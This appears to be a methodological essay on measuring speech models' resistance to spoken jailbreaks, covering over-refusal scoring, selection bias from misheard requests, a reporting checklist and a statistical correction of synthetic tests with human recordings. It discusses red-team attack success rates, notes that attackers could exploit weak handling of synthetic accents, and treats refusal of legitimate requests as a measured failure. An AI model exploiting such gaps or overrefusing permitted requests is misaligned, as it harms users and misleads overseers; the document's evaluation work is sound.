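$R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $O$ is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. GPT-Audio-Mini refused only 20.2% of the legitimate requests but scored just 39.2 out of 100, which implies that it refused about a quarter of the harmful ones.

A score like this would help compare voices. If a model refused human speakers more often whatever they asked, its attack success rate would fall and it would seem safer with people. The combined score would account for the unnecessary refusals.

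*AOR-Bench* is less suitable for checking whether a model heard a request correctly. Its speech is synthetic, and its requests can be recognized as harmless only from the background sound, such as a siren or kitchen noise. A refusal could mean that the model failed to detect that sound, not that it was too cautious. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average over-refusal rate fell in every model. Any answer that isn't a refusal also counts as a success, even nonsense. Ordinary harmless requests are a better control, especially if the same people record them in the same session as the harmful ones.

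### The trouble with scoring only understood requests

One way to use these checks is to discard the requests the model misunderstood. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) does this by testing whether the model understood each request and calculating its refusal rate only on those that pass. This removes most accidental safety, but it creates a selection problem because which requests remain depends on the voice.

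Suppose a test has 60 requests in everyday words and 40 with technical terms. The model complies with 5% of the everyday requests it understands and 25% of the technical ones, whoever is speaking. It understands all 100 requests in voice A. In voice B, it understands the 60 everyday requests but only 20 of the technical ones, and it gives harmless answers to the other 20.

| Requests scored | Voice A | Voice B |
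|---|---|---|
| Only those understood in that voice | 13 of 100 (13%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Those understood in both voices | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All requests | 13 of 100 (13%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

The first row makes voice B look safer, although the model is equally likely to comply with either voice on any request it understands. Voice B looks safer because the model failed to understand half of its technical requests, which were the type most likely to succeed. In another test, the misunderstood requests might be the ones the model nearly always refuses, which would make voice B look more dangerous.

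Restricting the comparison to requests that the model understood in both voices removes this distortion, and the two rates then match. This is only a partial remedy because it excludes the 20 technical requests that the model failed to understand in voice B, and nobody knows how the model would have answered them if it had understood. The results for all requests should also be reported, since they include the hard cases and show what a single attempt by each speaker would achieve.

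The restricted set also shrinks quickly as the number of voices grows. If a model understood each of six speakers 90% of the time, independently, it would understand only about 53% of requests from all six. Comparing each speaker separately with a synthetic voice that the model understood 98% of the time would retain about 88% of the requests in each comparison. The six comparisons would cover slightly different requests, but each would use the same requests for the human and synthetic voices.

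## How claims about voice robustness should be reported

Readers can allow for misheard requests, unusual voices or a small group of speakers only if developers describe their tests, and most developers of speech models report no safety tests. Savoldi and colleagues searched the model cards, technical reports and papers of 38 speech models for words such as "jailbreak", "toxicity" and "red teaming". They found documented safety evaluations for 11, eight of them in English only. The exceptions were Raon Speech (English and Korean), SeaLLMs-Audio (English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese) and Phi-4-Multimodal (eight languages). A keyword search can miss tests published elsewhere, so the true number may be a little higher.

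The survey also found large gaps in the documentation of commercial products. For GPT-realtime-2, which OpenAI launched in May with *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), Savoldi and colleagues found safety measures but no attack tests. For Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic, they found attack tests but no mention of the languages or type of input. The tests they found for Gemini 3 used text and images, although the model also accepts speech. Phi-4-Multimodal was among the best documented models, and its tests included speech, but Microsoft has not released the data.

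Savoldi and colleagues recorded the languages, inputs and methods of each evaluation, but not whether the test voices were human or synthetic. The number of developers who describe their test voices is therefore unknown and could be well below 11.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live

Voice products can have much fuller documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two full-duplex models and gives separate safety scores for two sets of prompts. One set comes from real users who chose to share their audio. OpenAI made the other by generating text from its safety policies and converting it to speech. The table compares the main model, GPT-Live-1, with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer.

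| Category | Users' prompts: AVM | Users' prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: AVM | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
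| Hate | not given | not given | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not given | not given | 0.61 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 improved in every category with synthetic prompts. With users' prompts, it improved clearly on illicit behaviour and self-harm and hardly changed in three other categories. On emotional reliance, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a drop that OpenAI says is not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the synthetic results would have thought this category had improved a lot.

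The voices may not explain any of the difference, because the two sets contain different requests. According to OpenAI, users' prompts are often more ambiguous, come after longer conversations and include persistent attempts to steer the model. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use. It also built the user set around cases that AVM handled imperfectly. This probably favours the new model, because two models rarely fail on exactly the same cases.

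OpenAI writes that it transcribed the users' audio and then generated GPT-Live-1's response, so the model may have received only text. If so, the scores measure its responses to users' words, not their voices. OpenAI also does not name the synthesiser or give the number of speakers, their accents or the recording conditions.

A company that already has recordings of users' spoken requests could run a large matched comparison without making new ones. It could have a stock synthetic voice read the transcripts, give the model both the original and synthetic audio, and compare the answers.

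### Four claims of rising strength

"Robust to spoken jailbreaks" can mean several things, and some need much more evidence than others.

| The model is robust to | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This set of synthetic files | Results for these files, with a check that the model understood them |
| Synthetic voices in general | Several synthesisers with several voices each, including some that the developer didn't use in training |
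| People reading in quiet rooms | Matched human recordings, from enough speakers to rule out a difference that matters |
| Users in ordinary conditions | Unscripted speech from a representative range of users, devices and places, tested on the finished product |

Most published jailbreak results support a claim only about the set of audio files tested. Developers can establish this narrow claim quite firmly. If they release the audio, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. The claim doesn't cover other voices, so doubts about them don't weaken it.

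For a claim about synthetic voices in general, the number of voices matters more than the number of clips. A test with 520 requests in one voice samples only one voice. Agreement between synthesisers also doesn't show that human speakers would get the same results. In earlier work on Turkish, Tuncer and colleagues found that test sets from nine synthesisers preserved the ranking of speech recognisers, but no set was more useful than 31 real recordings.

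A claim about human-recorded speech needs a matched comparison and an equivalence margin chosen in advance. It also needs more speakers than the six in *JALMBench*, the published test that comes closest to meeting these requirements.

The claim about ordinary users is the hardest to support, because people who read a sentence aloud don't choose their own words or react to the model's answers. Recordings of real use are the best source, but the sample has to reflect how often different situations occur. OpenAI made both of its GPT-Live test sets deliberately difficult and says they don't indicate safety rates in real use. Developers should also say which safeguards were active during testing. In GPT-Live, separate checks run during the conversation and can interrupt an answer or end the call, but the human testers worked without these checks.

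A stronger claim about robustness doesn't automatically include the weaker ones. A model that refuses harmful requests from people may still comply when the requests are in a badly synthesised Japanese accent. An attacker could use that weakness, because anyone can play synthetic speech to a voice assistant.

### What to report

Tuncer and colleagues end their study with a checklist for speech recognition tests that use synthetic audio. They ask researchers to name the synthesiser and voices, say whether they cloned any speakers and include a small set of real recordings from the same domain. Researchers should then report how well the synthetic set reproduces the ranking of systems, each system's error rate and the difficulty of individual sentences. They should also report the false alarm rate and how many real recordings the synthetic set is equivalent to.

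The same comparisons make sense for refusals, with harmful answers in place of transcription errors. But a jailbreak test needs more information, because a model can decline or misunderstand a request, and the same request can be made again. The first two items in the list below build on the checklist by Tuncer and colleagues, and the other eight are additions.

1. The synthesiser, its version and its voices. Two voices from one service can give very different results, as they did for Qwen2-Audio in *JALMBench*. Online services can also change, so the date of synthesis is useful.
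2. The intelligibility check, including the word error rate for each voice, the cut-off and the number of clips that failed. A strict cut-off removes the degraded audio in which refusals may be least reliable.
3. The number of speakers and their backgrounds, including their first languages and where they grew up. A label such as "Asian" doesn't identify an accent.
4. Whether people read the requests or spoke freely. Readers hesitate and restart less than people in conversation, so a model may find them easier to understand.
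5. The microphone and room, or a statement that the audio went in as a file. In the tests by Roh and colleagues, a simulated room greatly raised the attack success rate.
6. The comprehension rate for each voice and the method of measuring it. Otherwise, readers can't separate refusals from misheard requests.
7. The definition of the outcome and details of the judge. Readers need to know how the researchers counted empty answers, whether the judge saw the intended request or a transcript, and how often it agreed with people.
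8. The number of attempts per request. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.
9. Results for each speaker, with intervals that allow for clustering. An average can hide one person whom the model treats very differently.
10. Results for harmless requests in the same voices. A model that refuses nearly everything will also have a low attack success rate.

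Reports should disclose missing verdicts where they describe the judge. In RedVox, a moderation filter stopped the judge from evaluating about 300 answers, or 0.5% of the total. Savoldi and colleagues inspected 50 of them, found all 50 safe and counted the whole group as safe. That decision is reasonable and makes little difference to the results for a model like Voxtral. Disclosing it was still useful because it could matter more for GPT-realtime-2, whose unsafe rate was only 1%.

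### An overbroad claim and a supported one

Suppose a company announces, "Our assistant is robust to voice jailbreaks in all major accents, refusing 98% of harmful requests." Its test used 500 direct requests in English. One TTS service read them in three stock voices, and the assistant received each request once, as a clean audio file. The assistant gave 10 harmful answers, refused 455 requests, and gave harmless answers to 35 that it misunderstood.

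The announcement's 98% refusal rate is wrong because it counts misunderstood requests as refusals. The assistant refused only 91% of requests. If it had understood the other 35, the attack success rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 9%. Three synthetic voices from one service are also far too few to support a claim about "all major accents."

The test would support this statement instead:

"In October 2026, the assistant gave harmful answers to 10 of 500 direct harmful requests in English (2%, 95% confidence interval 1% to 4%). It refused 455 and gave harmless answers to 35 that it misunderstood. Three stock TTS voices, labelled American, British and Indian, read the requests, and the assistant received each request once as a clean audio file. It also refused 14 of 200 harmless requests in the same voices. The test did not cover human speakers, background noise or repeated attempts."

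In a full version, the company would name the service, the judge and the intelligibility check. For a headline, it could write "harmful answers to 2% of direct requests in three synthetic voices". This fits on a product page and doesn't suggest that the company tested human voices.

### Correcting a synthetic test with a small human sample

To make a claim about human readers, the company needs human recordings, but not of every request. It could synthesise the full list, have people record a random subset, and use the difference between the human and synthetic results on that subset to correct the synthetic rate for the full list.

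Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a formal method for combining a small number of accurate measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. In a jailbreak test, the accurate measurements are the model's answers to human speech, and the predictions are its answers to synthetic speech. Tuncer and colleagues drew on the method to express the value of a synthetic test set as a number of real recordings.

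The basic estimate of the attack success rate for human speakers is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - s_i)$$

The first term is the synthetic attack success rate on $N$ requests with no human recording. The second is the average difference between human and synthetic outcomes on the $n$ requests that people recorded. Each $s$ is 1 if the synthetic version draws a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and each $h$ is defined the same way for the human version.

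Suppose that the list has 1,200 requests, and 25 people record eight each, for a random subset of 200. The synthetic voice draws harmful answers to 200 of the other 1,000 requests, or 20%. These are the results for the 200 recorded requests:

| | Human: harmful answer | Human: no harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: harmful answer | 34 | 4 |
| Synthetic: no harmful answer | 12 | 150 |

Human speakers got 46 harmful answers and the synthetic voice got 38, so the correction is 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 20% rate gives an estimated rate of 24% for human speakers.

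The standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-s)}{n}}$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4.6 points. The human recordings alone would give 23%, plus or minus 5.8 points. With the synthetic results added, the 200 recordings are as informative as about 320 would be by themselves. These intervals treat every recording as independent. If outcomes for the same speaker have a correlation of 0.02, as in the earlier examples, the interval around the corrected estimate widens to about 4.8 points.

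Adding more synthetic requests soon does little to narrow the interval, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the human sample. Even with unlimited synthetic requests, the interval would be about plus or minus 3.9 points before allowing for differences between speakers.

The improvement also depends on whether the same requests succeed in both voices. Suppose that people still drew 46 harmful answers and the synthetic voice 38, but only 20 requests were in both groups. The estimate would still be 24%, but the interval would grow to 6.9 points, which is worse than ignoring the synthetic results. A refinement of the method avoids this by giving the synthetic results less weight when they predict the human ones poorly:

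$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{s}_N - \bar{s}_n)$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the human rate on the recorded requests, and $\bar{s}_N$ and $\bar{s}_n$ are the synthetic rates on the unrecorded and recorded requests. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives the basic estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the human recordings. The best weight is about 0.7 in the first example and 0.3 in the second, and the intervals become 4.2 and 5.5 points. So poor synthetic speech makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the estimate.

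### Conditions for using the correction

The recorded requests have to be a random sample of the whole list. But volunteers should be able to skip requests, as RedVox's could, and they may be most likely to skip the most disturbing ones. If a model responds to those requests differently, the correction will be wrong for the full list. Researchers should report which requests people skipped and limit the claim accordingly.

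The correction applies only to the model it was measured on. In *JALMBench*, human voices lowered SALMONN's rate but raised VITA-1.5's, so adjusting one model by the other's difference would make the estimate worse. Researchers can reuse the recordings for each new model, but they have to run the comparison again. The correction also applies only to the kinds of speakers and rooms in the sample. Recordings of twenty-five people reading in quiet offices can support a claim about people reading in that setting, but not about users in cars.

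The method works less well for very safe models, such as GPT-4o-Audio in *JALMBench*, because the correction then depends on a few outcomes and the usual interval formula becomes unreliable. If 200 independent human recordings produced no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Developers who want to claim a lower rate need more human recordings rather than a better synthesiser.

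Tuncer and colleagues recommend using the same human sample to choose the synthesiser and to report how good the synthetic set is. This reduces the number of recordings needed, but it probably makes the chosen synthesiser look a little better than it is, since part of its good match may be luck. Setting aside some of the recordings for the final comparison would avoid this. Tuncer and colleagues leave the question of how small the sample can be to future work.

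### Is human recording too expensive to require?

Researchers could object that requiring human recordings would prevent small groups from running voice safety tests. These groups would have to find speakers, obtain consent and look after anyone who may dislike what they are asked to say. They would have to repeat this work for each language. Many volunteers won't agree to the public release of their recordings, so other groups may have to make their own.

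The amount of speech needed is less of an obstacle. At RedVox's average length of six seconds, 200 requests make 20 minutes of audio, or less than a minute from each of 25 people. By comparison, Savoldi and colleagues needed about 850 GPU hours to run the full RedVox collection through the five open models. Preparing and supervising the recordings takes much longer than the speaking, but researchers can reuse the recordings to test many models.

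Making the requirement depend on the claim would answer the objection better. A small group could publish a purely synthetic test if it claimed robustness only to the voices it had used. It would need human recordings only if it made claims about robustness to human speakers. Researchers could still use cheap synthetic tests to find weaknesses, compare very different models and check whether an update has made a model worse.

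This answer works well for research papers but less well for products. A company could make a narrow claim in its system card and still let customers assume that its assistant is safe for everyone who talks to it. Offering a voice assistant to the public invites people to rely on it in ordinary conditions, so it is reasonable to expect evidence from human speech before a wide release, even if the company never uses the word "robust". Large companies are also the best able to provide this evidence, since some already have permission to use recordings from their users.

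Smaller developers could share the cost of one set of human recordings and have an independent host test their models on it. The host would need to replace some recordings periodically, because developers who saw their scores after every update could gradually fit their models to the test.
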